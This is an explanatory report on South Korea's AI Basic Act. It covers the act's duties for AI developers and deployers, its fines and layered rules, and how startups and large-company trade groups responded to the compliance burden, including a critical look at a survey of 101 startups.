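# How South Korean startups and industry reacted to the compliance burden of the AI Basic Act

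## What the AI Basic Act requires of companies

The AI Basic Act, sometimes called the AI Framework Act, is South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence. Its full title describes it as a framework act for developing AI and laying a basis for trust in it. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act does not concern compliance. According to the contents page published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), one chapter covers support for research, training data, small firms and data centres, while the main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36.

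Startups called the burden of those articles undue and said they were not ready for it, according to law professor Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). The burden depends a good deal on who is covered and which breaches draw a fine.

### Passage, and the claim to be first

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, combining 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and companies then had a year to prepare. Park describes lawmakers as keen to legislate early. Nine days before the final vote, the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing the bill and amending any unfinished parts later. In April 2025 the lawmaker Jeonga Hwang proposed postponing the Act for three years, but her bill got too little support in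 committee.

Whether the law was the world's first depends on what one counts. The Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation*, reporting on a January 2026 government briefing, called the law the first of its kind in the world. Six months later, the 이데일리 headline *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) ranked it second.

The EU adopted its AI Act first, in 2024, but is applying it in stages and has postponed some of them. According to a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, the EU's transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, while its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, now start in December 2027 (이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*). South Korea brought its equivalent rules into force on a single day. Park's wording, the earliest "fully implemented horizontal AI law", is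 therefore more accurate. "Horizontal" means that one set of rules applies to all industries.

### Who the law covers

The duties fall on "AI business operators," which Article 2 of the Act divides into two kinds. One kind, the developer, builds AI and provides it to others. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a law firm's guide for content companies, lists Naver, the Korean internet company behind the HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as examples.

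A deployer offers a product or service that runs on another supplier's AI. The Hwawoo lawyer's typical example is an online shop that connects a bought-in large language model, the kind of system that powers ChatGPT, to its customer-service chat. The shop is a deployer even though it has trained nothing, and it must notify its customers under the Act. A firm can also hold several roles at once. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) notes that a firm that builds its own generative model and uses it to assess loans is both developer and deployer, and takes on the duties for both generative and high-impact AI.

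These definitions set no size threshold, and an individual can qualify. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, said at the January briefing that someone who builds an image generator as a hobby or a one-off falls outside the law, but becomes an operator by keeping it running and updated for promotional or commercial purposes. The Act also defines an AI system broadly. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the term covers any AI-based system that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some degree of autonomy. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the Assembly should narrow this definition to systems that create new governance problems.

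The Act's duties mostly do not apply to purely internal use of AI. A company does not become a deployer just because its staff summarise their own documents with a chatbot. If a firm is already an operator, the Enforcement Decree, the binding government regulation that fills in the Act's details, lifts all or part of the notice and labelling duties for AI that the firm uses only for its own work. People who publish what AI tools produce also have no duties under the Act. For example, a YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is classed as a "user".

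The ministry's guidelines define "user" broadly. Park gives the example of an employer that picks staff with hiring software developed by one firm and resold by a startup. The EU's AI Act gives the employer duties towards the applicants, whereas the Korean guidelines treat the employer as a user, so the developer and the startup carry the duties and the employer is among those they must protect. The terminology makes this harder to follow, because EU law calls such an employer a "deployer". The law firm Cooley warns that the Korean categories do not correspond to the European ones.

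Park doubts that courts would accept this reading. The statute refers to offering products or services "by use of" a developer's AI, which fits the employer at least as well as the reseller, and judges need not follow a ministry guideline. Park is not a neutral observer, having sat on the presidential council that called for changes to the Act, but the textual point is serious. An office that summarises its own documents looks safe on either reading, because it offers no product or service to anyone else. A hospital or bank that uses bought-in AI to serve the public relies much more on the guideline.

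The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It does not cover AI used solely for national defence or security.

### The duties, article by article

Shin & Kim expect the notice and labelling duties in Article 31 to affect businesses more than any others. A firm whose product uses high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance. Generative AI here means systems that produce text, sound, images and similar output by imitating the data they learned from. A firm that provides generative AI must also mark the output as AI-generated. Where sound, images or video are hard to tell from the real thing, users must be able to recognise the notice or mark clearly, with some leeway for artistic work. The shop in the earlier example could give its advance notice in its terms of use or on the chat screen. The Decree drops or reduces these duties where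 the use of AI is already obvious.

Article 32 concerns high-performance AI and reaches very few firms. The Decree sets three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- training that took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total
- state-of-the-art AI technology
- a level of risk that could broadly and seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights

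A firm whose AI system was trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and report the results to the science minister. The ministry chose this threshold with American practice in mind. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of November 2025, notes that California uses the same number, while the EU's threshold is 10^25.

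In January 2026 the ministry said that no system yet met the threshold. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 3.8 × 10^26, which would put both over the computing limit. The ministry may not have accepted such estimates, or may have been referring to the other two conditions. The discrepancy mattered little to Korean startups at the time because, according to Park, no Korean model had reached the computing limit.

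Article 33 requires every operator to check, before offering a product, whether it is high-impact AI, meaning a system that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights and that is used in a listed field. The listed fields include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, health care, medical devices, the use of biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, public bodies' decisions about citizens, and the assessment of pupils up to secondary school. The government can add fields by decree. The ministry interprets the category narrowly and largely excludes systems in which a person makes the final decision. A firm that is unsure whether its product qualifies may file a confirmation request, and the ministry must then decide.

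If the answer is yes, Article 34 follows. The operator must:

- draw up and run a risk management plan
- plan how to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, as far as this is technically feasible
- draw up and run a plan to protect users
- put people in charge of overseeing the system
- document all this and keep the records, for five years under the Decree

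It must also post the main points of the three plans at its premises or on its website, with the name and contact details of whoever supervises the system, but it may leave out trade secrets.

The ministry's guideline on Article 34 breaks these headings into 23 items, by a count of Park's table, and 17 of them apply to both developers and deployers. Four apply only to developers, such as the overview of training data, and two apply only to deployers, both about carrying out the explanation plan. Most of the items therefore apply to a startup that only resells a high-impact system. Makers of digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships can satisfy all or part of Article 34 by complying with the strict laws of their own sectors.

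Under Article 35, a weaker provision, operators of high-impact AI "shall endeavor" to assess its effect on people's basic rights beforehand. Public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed, so companies that sell to government have a commercial incentive to do the assessment more than a legal duty.

Article 36 requires large foreign operators with no address or office in South Korea to appoint a domestic representative. Meeting any one of these tests is enough:

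- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or about $662 million at the rate in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year, about $6.6 million
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disregarding a corrective order under the Act

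The representative submits safety reports and confirmation requests on the firm's behalf. At the January briefing the ministry said that only Google and OpenAI then met the criteria.

### Which breaches draw a fine

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists the three breaches for which Article 43 allows a fine: failing to give advance notice that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and failing to obey an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation. Breaching the other duties can lead to a fine, if at all, only when a company disobeys such an order.

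| Article | Duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance | Fine |
| 31(2) and (3) | Mark AI-made output | Order to stop or correct; fine if the firm disobeys |
| 32 | Manage and report risks of high-performance AI | Order to stop or correct; fine if the firm disobeys |
| 33 | Check whether a product is high-impact | None of its own |
| 34(1) | Take safety measures for high-impact AI | Order to stop or correct; fine if the firm disobeys |
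| 35 | Try to assess effects on basic rights | None |
| 36(1) | Appoint a domestic representative | Fine |

The ministry cannot fine a startup merely for failing to label an AI-generated image. It must first open a fact-finding investigation under Article 40, establish the violation and order the firm to correct it. It can impose a fine only if the firm disobeys that order. Skipping the Article 33 check on whether a product is high-impact AI carries no penalty, but a firm that wrongly assumes its product is not high-impact may be breaching Article 34 without knowing it.

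The EU's AI Act, by comparison, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations. The Korean fine is small even for a young company, and the ministry has put off investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in serious cases. An order to suspend a service could harm a company more, especially if the service is its only product.

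### Four layers of rules

The Act gives little detail, so companies had to wait for three further layers of rules before they could see what compliance involved. The first is the Enforcement Decree, which sets the thresholds and the main exceptions. Under the Decree, the science ministry issues notices (*gosi*) that specify how firms are to meet particular duties. The lowest layer consists of five guidelines, which cover transparency, the safety of high-performance AI, how to identify high-impact AI, the duties of its operators, and impact assessment.

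The ministry launched a drafting group of about 80 experts in January 2025. It released a draft Decree on 8 September, then two draft notices and the five draft guidelines on 17 September. Formal consultation on the Decree ran from 12 November to 22 December. The president signed the final version on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. It took effect with the Act the next day, so companies had one day with the final Decree after four months with drafts. DLA Piper dates the publication of the finished guidance to 22 January.

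The guidelines contain the most practical detail but have the least legal weight. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes them as interpretive and likely to evolve. The ministry can improve a guideline quickly when firms complain, but a firm that has organized its business around one has no assurance that a court would read the Act the same way.

### Amendments so far

The Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act had come into force, and the government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026. Some parts needed no further rules and applied from 22 January, including the reorganisation of the National AI Strategy Committee, which is chaired by the president and steers AI policy. The rest took effect on 21 July, together with a revised Decree.

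Nearly all of the July changes support the industry, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) shows. Public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy, ministries can direct state venture capital towards AI startups, and universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission. The main change to operators' duties is in Article 35, which now requires impact assessments to take account of people who have difficulty using AI. The changes also introduced a procedure for confirming that a product uses AI, so that public buyers can favour it. This procedure is separate from the similarly named confirmation request under Article 33 and does not determine whether a product is high-impact.

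Lawmakers filed nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and all were still pending on 7 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would lighten or divide up the labelling duty, while others would add controls on AI agents or on AI that manages workers. In October, 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, reported for the news agency Newspim that an amendment on training data had passed. It requires data built through government projects to go into a shared "AI Hub". On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided to revise the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

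## The startups' case: unclear rules and too few people to follow them

For many startups, complying with the AI Basic Act should be fairly cheap, sometimes requiring little more than a notice in the terms of use. Their complaint is mostly about first having to work out whether they are operators, whether their products are high-impact AI and which exceptions they can use. This takes roughly as much reading at a company of ten people as at one of ten thousand, but the larger company has a legal department to do it, while the smaller one has to rely on a founder, an engineer or an outside lawyer.

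A startup that sells software for ranking job applicants may have a high-impact product, because hiring is one of the Act's listed fields. It would then need the plans and records that Article 34 requires. If a person at the client company makes the final decision, the product probably falls outside the category under the ministry's narrow reading, and the startup may have to do little beyond checking whether the product is high-impact. The product's status therefore depends partly on how clients use the ranking, which the startup does not control. The startup also has to guess early, because adding human oversight and record-keeping to a finished product costs more than designing them in.

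Small firms have to meet the same requirements as large ones. In September 2026 Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports South Korean startups and lobbies for them, published 12 policy demands, with AI regulation near the top. Its co-head, Lee Gi-dae, asked for rules "proportional to company size and actual risk", according to Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances... 12 startup issues* (2026). Those two criteria can conflict, because a five-person firm's hiring software may screen as many applicants as a large firm's.

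### One employee and 420 pages

*Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, published by The Asia Business Daily around the time the Act took effect, describes the problem inside one AI startup. The company was in its Series B round, usually the second large round of venture funding, and one employee, "Mr. A", handled policy and external relations alone. Reviewing 420 pages of lower-level rules and guidelines left him almost no time for other work. He still thought his firm was better off than most, since many startups have nobody in that job. An industry official told the newspaper that most startups have no in-house lawyers, and that those that understood the seriousness of the matter were busy visiting law firms.

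Besides reading the rules, a firm must rewrite its notices to users, work out which functions of its service use AI, and set up internal checks, according to The Asia Business Daily. This work takes developers away from the product.

This account comes from one anonymous employee, and most firms will not need all 420 pages. One of the five guidelines, for example, covers high-performance AI, a class that no Korean model had reached. A specialist lawyer could set that guideline aside in minutes. The burden the startups mean is the reading that someone new to the Act has to do before they can safely do the same.

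The timetable made things worse, because the ministry released the finished guidelines only the day before the Act took effect. Firms had some idea of what to expect from earlier drafts, but they still had to check what had changed. In December, an official at the Korea Internet Corporations Association, a trade body for internet companies, had told The Korea Times (2025) that the Enforcement Decree would arrive too late for companies to prepare, and that this would be "particularly overwhelming for startups". *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, later judged the government's own preparations in 2025 insufficient despite some progress.

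### Complaints older than the rules

Industry groups were calling the Act unclear before the ministry had drafted any rules under it. On 31 December 2024, five days after the Assembly passed the Act, the internet association's research institute published a paper on what it called the law's paradox. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the paper argued that the Act defines high-impact AI by its significant impact on life, safety and basic rights but sets no specific standards, so a firm in the early stages of development cannot easily judge whether the rules will cover its product. The institute also objected that the government could open an investigation on the basis of a simple complaint.

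Startup Alliance took up both points in April 2025, when the Decree was still unwritten. Its report asked whether the Act was a foundation for industry or the beginning of regulation, and The Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on Key Issues of AI Basic Act* lists the five problems it raised:

- the unclear definition of high-impact AI
- the breadth of the labelling duty for generative AI
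- overlaps and conflicts with existing laws
- unclear conditions for fact-finding investigations
- the risk that a few institutions would monopolise AI inspection and certification

The government had partly addressed several of these concerns by the time the Act took effect. The Decree's exceptions for products under strict sector laws reduced the overlap with those laws, and the ministry had put off most investigations. The main help with the definition of high-impact AI came only in a guideline.

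Later in 2025 Startup Alliance held a debate at the National Assembly with the Korea Venture Startup Association and Jeonga Hwang, the lawmaker who had proposed postponing the Act for three years. Venture Square's *Startup Alliance Holds Discussion* records several concerns about unclear rules. Kim Joo-hee, a professor at Dongduk Women's University, warned that certification without specific standards would mean long procedures and high costs for startups. Yoo Byung-jun, a business professor at Seoul National University, said that in South Korea the interpretation of a rule can change when the official in charge changes. If he is right, firms cannot rely for long on the answers they obtain.

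The speakers disagreed on the remedy. Sangchul Park, the law professor cited above, supported the three-year postponement. Jeon Seong-min of Gachon University called it a stopgap that would do little without wider reform. Lim Jeong-geun, chief executive of BHSN, preferred self-regulation based on transparency, with a central body to settle cases where ministries interpret the rules differently. Kim Kyung-man, the science ministry official responsible for AI policy, replied that more than 90% of the ministry's work on AI was support for industry. He agreed that hasty regulation was unwise and promised another round of consultation.

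### The survey of 101 startups

Startup Alliance released a survey of 101 AI startups' readiness for the Act on 3 December 2025, seven weeks before it took effect. The Asia Business Daily reported the results in *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*. Only two firms (2%) had a response plan and were preparing. Another 49 (48.5%) did not know the details of the law and were unprepared, and 49 more (48.5%) knew of the law but had not done enough about it.

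Those three groups add up to 100 of the 101 firms, so the published breakdown leaves one out. The headline figure of 98% counts every firm except the two with a plan, or 99 of 101. Counting only the firms that described themselves as unprepared gives 98 of 101, or 97%. That difference is trivial, but the headline figure also combines firms that had never looked at the law with firms that had perhaps done some of the work, which matters more.

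Startup Alliance also asked which part of the Act restricted companies most. The table converts the percentage for each answer into a number of firms and lists the Act's corresponding requirement beside it.

| Provision named as most restrictive | Share | Firms | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety certification | 27.7% | 28 | Voluntary |
| Dataset transparency | 23.8% | 24 | Developers of high-impact AI outline their training data, as far as technically feasible |
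| Designating, registering and verifying high-risk AI | 17.8% | 18 | Firms check for themselves; a confirmation request is optional |
| Labelling generative AI output | 15.8% | 16 | Applies to providers of generative AI, with exceptions |

The other 15 firms gave another answer or none. Just over half of the sample, 52 firms, chose either a certificate that the Act does not require or a data duty that applies only to some developers. Labelling, which affects far more businesses, came last of the four. Some respondents may have expected customers to demand certification even though the law does not. Others had probably misunderstood the Act. That misunderstanding would support the complaint that startups could not tell what applied to them, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which requirements burden them most.

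Startup Alliance asked firms what made each provision a burden, and the most common answer was "unclear standards". Firms were unsure how far the notice duty extends, what counts as generative AI and how to recognise high-impact AI. Some also named practical work, such as certification procedures and explaining their data. The Asia Business Daily concludes that most companies found the uncertainty harder than the regulations themselves. These answers are the best evidence for the startups' central claim, although they reflect what firms expected, not what they had spent.

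Startup Alliance made four recommendations, all for the government to consider before it finalised the Decree:

- set concrete criteria and realistic procedures for high-impact AI
- vary the labelling duty by type of media and level of risk
- apply the computing threshold to the AI model
- recognise that postponing investigations and keeping fines small will not remove the regulatory risk

The third recommendation concerns the limit of 10^26 operations for high-performance AI. Counting by model would make it clearer whose computing counts when a product combines several models or runs on one that another company trained. This was a remote concern for startups. The fourth recommendation anticipated the government's main concession, a delay in enforcement, and rejected it as insufficient because firms would still not know which duties they had.

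### How far to trust the 98%

Startup Alliance was campaigning on the Act when it ran the survey, and had published a report critical of the law eight months earlier. Firms that follow Startup Alliance, or reply to a survey about regulation, may be more worried than other firms. The Asia Business Daily did not report how Startup Alliance found the 101 firms it surveyed.

이, a senior researcher at Startup Alliance, describes an earlier poll, also of 101 AI startups, about the new government's AI policies. It ran online from 10 to 19 September 2025 through Remember, a business-networking platform, and was open to any startup that developed or provided a product using AI. Because the sample sizes match, the December figures may come from the same firms, though the match does not prove it. If they do, most of the firms could have answered before the ministry released the draft guidelines on 17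 September.

Nearly half of the firms in the September sample, 46 of 101, were at Series B or later, which in this survey meant investment of at least 5 billion won (about $3.3 million). The firms' priorities complicate the claim that regulation weighs most on the smallest. Only two of the 17 firms at the seed stage, the earliest, ranked regulatory reform first among the policies they hoped for, compared with eight of the 27 at Series B. 이 concludes that regulation matters more as a startup grows, while the youngest firms mainly want data and computing power. A firm without a lawyer probably still finds the Act harder to read than a firm with one, but many of the youngest firms had more pressing problems, and some may not yet have run into the rules.

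Sample size is a lesser worry. If the 101 firms had been a random sample, the share of all AI startups with a plan could still have been as high as perhaps 7%. So unless the sample was badly skewed, very few startups were ready.

But few firms are ready for any new law of this kind. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, from the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce (KVK), reports that half of Dutch entrepreneurs did not know about the EU's AI Act and only 2–3% were actively preparing for it. The comparison is loose because the Dutch survey covered businesses in general, while Startup Alliance asked only firms that work with AI, which had more reason to prepare. Still, Startup Alliance's 2% figure cannot by itself show that the Korean law was unusually obscure.

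The survey's timing also limits what it can establish. Firms answered before the president signed the final Decree and before the ministry finished its guidelines, so some may sensibly have waited for the final text before paying a lawyer. An unprepared firm has not necessarily been harmed, since it may turn out to owe its users a single notice or nothing.

A later study came closer to measuring the cost of compliance. *Flexible digital rules could add 21,000 jobs in Korea* (Lee, 2026) describes a survey of 500 people in the startup sector by Oxford Economics, a consultancy. More than three-quarters of respondents said that compliance took over 5% of operating costs, and 44% of that group, or about a third of all respondents, put it above 15%. The question covered all digital regulation, including privacy and security rules that predate the AI Basic Act, so the results don't show how much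 of the cost comes from this law. The study's sponsor, Digital Property Asia, is a coalition of startups and smaller firms with an interest in the outcome.

### Vague answers and paused launches

On 6 January 2026, about two weeks before the Act took effect, Startup Alliance and Hwang brought startups back to the National Assembly for a roundtable. The complaints, reported in the Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*, had changed little since the previous April, even though companies by then had drafts of the Decree and all five guidelines. Choi Seongjin, head of the Startup Growth Research Institute, said the provisions on high-impact AI, labelling and risk management still lacked clear criteria and procedures. Choi Jiyeong of the Korea Startup Forum said startups often lack the people and money to respond when rules change, and asked for clear interpretations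 and support to lower the cost of compliance.

Lee Hoyoung, founder and chief executive of Toonsquare, said that the boundaries between users, service providers and developers were unclear in practice, and that the rules did not suit classrooms or content production. Jung Jieun, who founded and runs the startup KODIT, asked how a firm should measure AI's share of a work when someone has used AI to edit only part of it. Hwang conceded that concerns remained and promised to keep improving the law after it took effect.

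*Why South Korea is vying to be first to regulate AI* (Jie, 2026), a Korea Herald article, reports that some firms had already delayed launches and updates because they did not know what the law would require. It quotes an industry source who could not tell whether the firm's product was high-impact AI. The source had asked the ministry, "but so far the answers have been vague".

This is a serious claim, but the evidence for it is thin. Jie names no firm or product and does not say how many launches were late or for how long. The sources had an obvious reason to stay anonymous, since the ministry they were criticising would soon be enforcing the law on them. Officials could hardly have given a firm ruling before the Decree was final, which may explain their vague answers but would not have helped a company planning a February launch.

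Jie also writes that 98% of startups had yet to begin formal compliance steps, citing unclear guidance. This overstates the survey, in which nearly half of the firms knew of the law and described their measures only as insufficient. The same two percentages appear throughout the coverage from those weeks, including in The Korea Times and on the trade site KoreaTechDesk. These reports take their figures from one survey by one organisation, so the evidence is narrower than the amount of coverage suggests.

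Startups could not rely on the press to learn the rules either. Jie reported that all AI-generated images, video and audio must carry a visible label, while KoreaTechDesk reported later the same month that works such as webtoons and animations could use invisible watermarks instead. A founder who read only Jie's report would have planned for a stricter law than the one that took effect.

When the Act came into force on 22 January 2026, Lim Jung-wook, co-head of Startup Alliance, said that many founders were frustrated because key details remained unsettled. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reported that he described "a bit of resentment" among them at having to go first. A firm complying with an established law can look at earlier rulings, copy another company's documents or hire a lawyer who has handled similar cases. Korean startups had none of that at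 home, and little to borrow from Europe, where most of the comparable duties had not yet begun.

### The predicted chilling effect

Startup Alliance's larger fear was that the uncertainty would lead firms to build less ambitious products. Jung Jooyeon, a senior expert there, told The Asia Business Daily that startups were increasingly treating their technology as high-impact AI in advance. She said they would rather be careful from the development stage than build something and see the business fail because of the Act. Ynetnews also reports concern that vague wording would push companies towards safe but less innovative approaches.

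A startup that wrongly assumes its product is high-impact wastes some money on plans and records, but one that wrongly assumes the opposite may have to rebuild a product that customers already use, or obey an order to suspend it. If the startup has only one product, the second mistake could put it out of business. So it prepares as if the product were high-impact, or drops the feature that might put the product in that category, such as fully automatic decisions. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this effect, because nobody counts the features that firms decide not to build.

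For a founder who thinks only about fines, however, the Act's penalties mostly encourage assuming that a product is not high-impact. There is no penalty for skipping the high-impact check, and a company can be fined for neglecting the safety measures only after it disobeys an order. The chilling effect must therefore come from some stronger pressure, such as a bank or hospital that will not buy without proof of compliance, or an investor who dislikes open legal questions. Startup Alliance's warning that small fines do not remove the risk makes most sense if it refers to pressures like these.

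Nearly half of the surveyed firms did not know the details of the law, and firms that had not heard of a category could not have designed around it. Any chilling effect in early 2026 would therefore have fallen mainly on the better-informed half, including startups with an employee like Mr. A. Jung gave no examples or numbers, so her remark is best read as a plausible forecast from someone who talks to many startups.

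Ten months later, on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar that companies willing to obey the Act still sometimes could not tell whether it covered them (ZDNet Korea, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, 2026). Kang's main example was a lender that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The lender could argue that it is not an operator because it provides customers with loans, not AI, even though the system affects every applicant. The unclear wording might therefore let a company escape a duty, the reverse of what startups feared.

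Kang also said some companies were considering going beyond the law by creating their own "medium-risk" group for services that are not high-impact AI but could still harm consumers. This is a mild form of the extra caution Jung predicted, since the companies planned to supervise these services more closely and Kang did not report that any had dropped one.

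## What large companies and trade associations want changed

Large South Korean companies also find the Act's definitions unclear. Their complaints are mostly about which company in a supply chain should be responsible for each duty and how many ordinary business systems the definitions cover.

The most detailed domestic list comes from the Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which speaks mainly for large companies. On 29 October 2026 it announced that it had sent the science ministry 19 proposals based on its members' opinions, according to the Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). Some are narrow, such as a request for clearer criteria for AI used in drug research. A year earlier, the FKI, which represents more than 460 leaders across major business sectors, was asking for tax and administrative measures to expand AI, according to MLex's *Group of top South Korean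 firms calls for more incentives* (2025).

Kwon Hyuk-min, the FKI's head of growth strategy, wants duties to fit the actual risk of the AI and the role of each company. Startup Alliance had asked for rules proportional to risk and company size. The two proposals could treat a very small firm differently if its role carries heavy duties.

### AI shared within a business group

The FKI's first proposal concerns in-house AI, which more companies now build and share with staff and affiliates. The law does not make clear whether affiliates can count as one firm under the Decree's exceptions for in-house AI. If a holding company builds an assistant for drafting contracts and shares it with five subsidiaries, it is arguably providing AI to others, because each subsidiary is a separate legal entity. That would make the holding company a developer.

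The FKI wants the rules to separate in-house AI from services for outside customers. It also wants AI shared among a group's affiliates to count as in-house if the group meets security and management requirements. The request excludes high-impact AI, so it would not help a group that uses a shared system to rank job applicants. With that limit, the proposal looks reasonable, because most of the people who would otherwise receive the notices are employees who know what the tool is.

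Few startups have affiliates, so few would benefit. A startup that sells office AI to a large group would still have to give notice, while the group would not have to for a version it built itself. But the group is unlikely to choose between them on the basis of one notice.

### Who answers when a general tool becomes high-impact

Developers and deployers now share the notice, labelling and risk management duties, and the FKI wants to divide these duties by role. Its main example is a company that turns another firm's general office AI into a high-impact service. The FKI argues that the company that changed the use should carry the risk management duties.

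Foreign suppliers had made much the same request a year earlier. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a US trade body funded by its members, including Google, Amazon and Meta. In its comments on the draft Decree, CCIA (2025) proposed that a deployer should count as the "high-impact AI developer" if it substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use that the original developer did not intend. CCIA argued that whoever controls the final application can best assess its risks, and that the original developer should not be held responsible for changes it neither intended nor controlled. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule.

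The draft Decree already offered deployers some relief. According to CCIA, a deployer would count as having taken the safety measures if the developer had already taken them and the deployer did not significantly change the system's functions. That would help a startup that resells a finished hiring product, but not one that builds its own on a general language model, because the model's developer had no reason to prepare a risk management plan for hiring.

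Both the FKI and CCIA proposals would treat the second startup as a developer. CCIA's could be harsher, because a startup reclassified this way might have to give the overview of training data, describing data it had never seen. The exception for what is not technically feasible may be of little help to a firm with no lawyer. Many startups do not modify the model, but write instructions for it and build an interface around it. It is unclear whether this counts as substantial modification under CCIA's test, but it would plainly count as a change of use, which is the FKI's test.

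But startups that make general tools would benefit. If a bank's software subsidiary turned a startup's document reader into a loan-screening service, the subsidiary would have to manage the risks.

Park's objection to treating business customers as protected users also favours a clearer division of responsibility between developers and deployers, since these customers often have substantial control over how a system operates. The argument is persuasive for a hospital or a bank, but weaker for a ten-person company using an OpenAI model, which controls the use but knows little about the model.

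iNews24's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026) reports that Han Seung-hye, of the Korea Internet Corporations Association's research institute, warned at a forum on 30 November 2026 that service providers might have to answer for technical elements they cannot change. The association's members include Naver and the messaging company Kakao. Han was discussing a separate law on protecting AI users, still at the planning stage, but a deployer of high-impact AI could make the same objection to the AI Basic Act.

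### Handing over documents instead of publishing them

The FKI also objects to the duty to publish the main points of the safety plans for high-impact AI. It says much of this material is core technical information, so companies can disclose little of it. Deployers, who need the details, may not get them because developers only have to "endeavour" to supply them. The FKI wants to end the duty to publish to the general public and instead require developers to give deployers their material on risk management, explanation and user protection.

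Of the FKI's proposals, this one would probably help startup deployers most. A small company has little bargaining power over a large model supplier, and a legal right to the documents would partly make up for that. It would also make the previous proposal fairer, since a firm that has to manage a system's risks needs to know how the system works. But startups that develop high-impact AI would have to prepare documents for every customer, although much of the material would be the same each time.

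CCIA agrees with the FKI about publication but would give deployers less. It wants to abolish or sharply reduce the publication duty, which it says goes beyond the Act, and to let the ministry inspect the documents in confidence. If some publication remains, it wants companies to be able to withhold personal, security and commercially sensitive information as well as trade secrets. CCIA's draft wording would still only require developers to "endeavour" to cooperate with deployers. CCIA also wants deployers to take the main responsibility for risk management and impact assessments, even when they have not repurposed anything. A startup deploying AI could therefore have more duties without a firm right to the information it needs to perform them.

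Neither proposal does much to help people evaluated by an AI system. A rejected loan applicant can read a lender's website but would not have access to documents that two companies exchange.

### Which systems count as generative AI

The Act's definition of generative AI covers text, sound, images and "other outputs" that imitate input data. The FKI fears that such outputs could include a score or a probability. A system that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription, or recommends a pair of shoes, might then need an advance notice and a label on its results. The FKI wants to limit the definition to AI whose purpose is to create things such as text, pictures and video.

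The feared reading, that predictive models count as generative AI, is strained. A model that estimates the chance of a cancelled subscription does not imitate customer records in the way an image generator imitates pictures. But the open-ended wording does not rule this reading out, and the public would lose little protection if the definition were clearer. Systems that score people for loans or jobs could still be high-impact AI, and their operators would then have to give advance notice however generative AI is defined. A clearer definition would mainly benefit firms with low-stakes prediction and recommendation products, including startups.

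ITIF wants to narrow a different definition, that of an "AI system". It accepts donations from companies, including large technology firms, and generally favours light regulation of technology. It argues that the Act's definition could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet, and that words such as "autonomy" and "adaptability" have no clear technical meaning. Its alternative covers systems that use machine learning, with parameters unknown to the provider or user, to work out how to reach a set of goals. This would exclude older, rule-based software. It would not do what the FKI wants, because most modern recommendation systems use machine learning and ITIF's wording explicitly includes predictions and recommendations.

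### Further demands from the foreign groups

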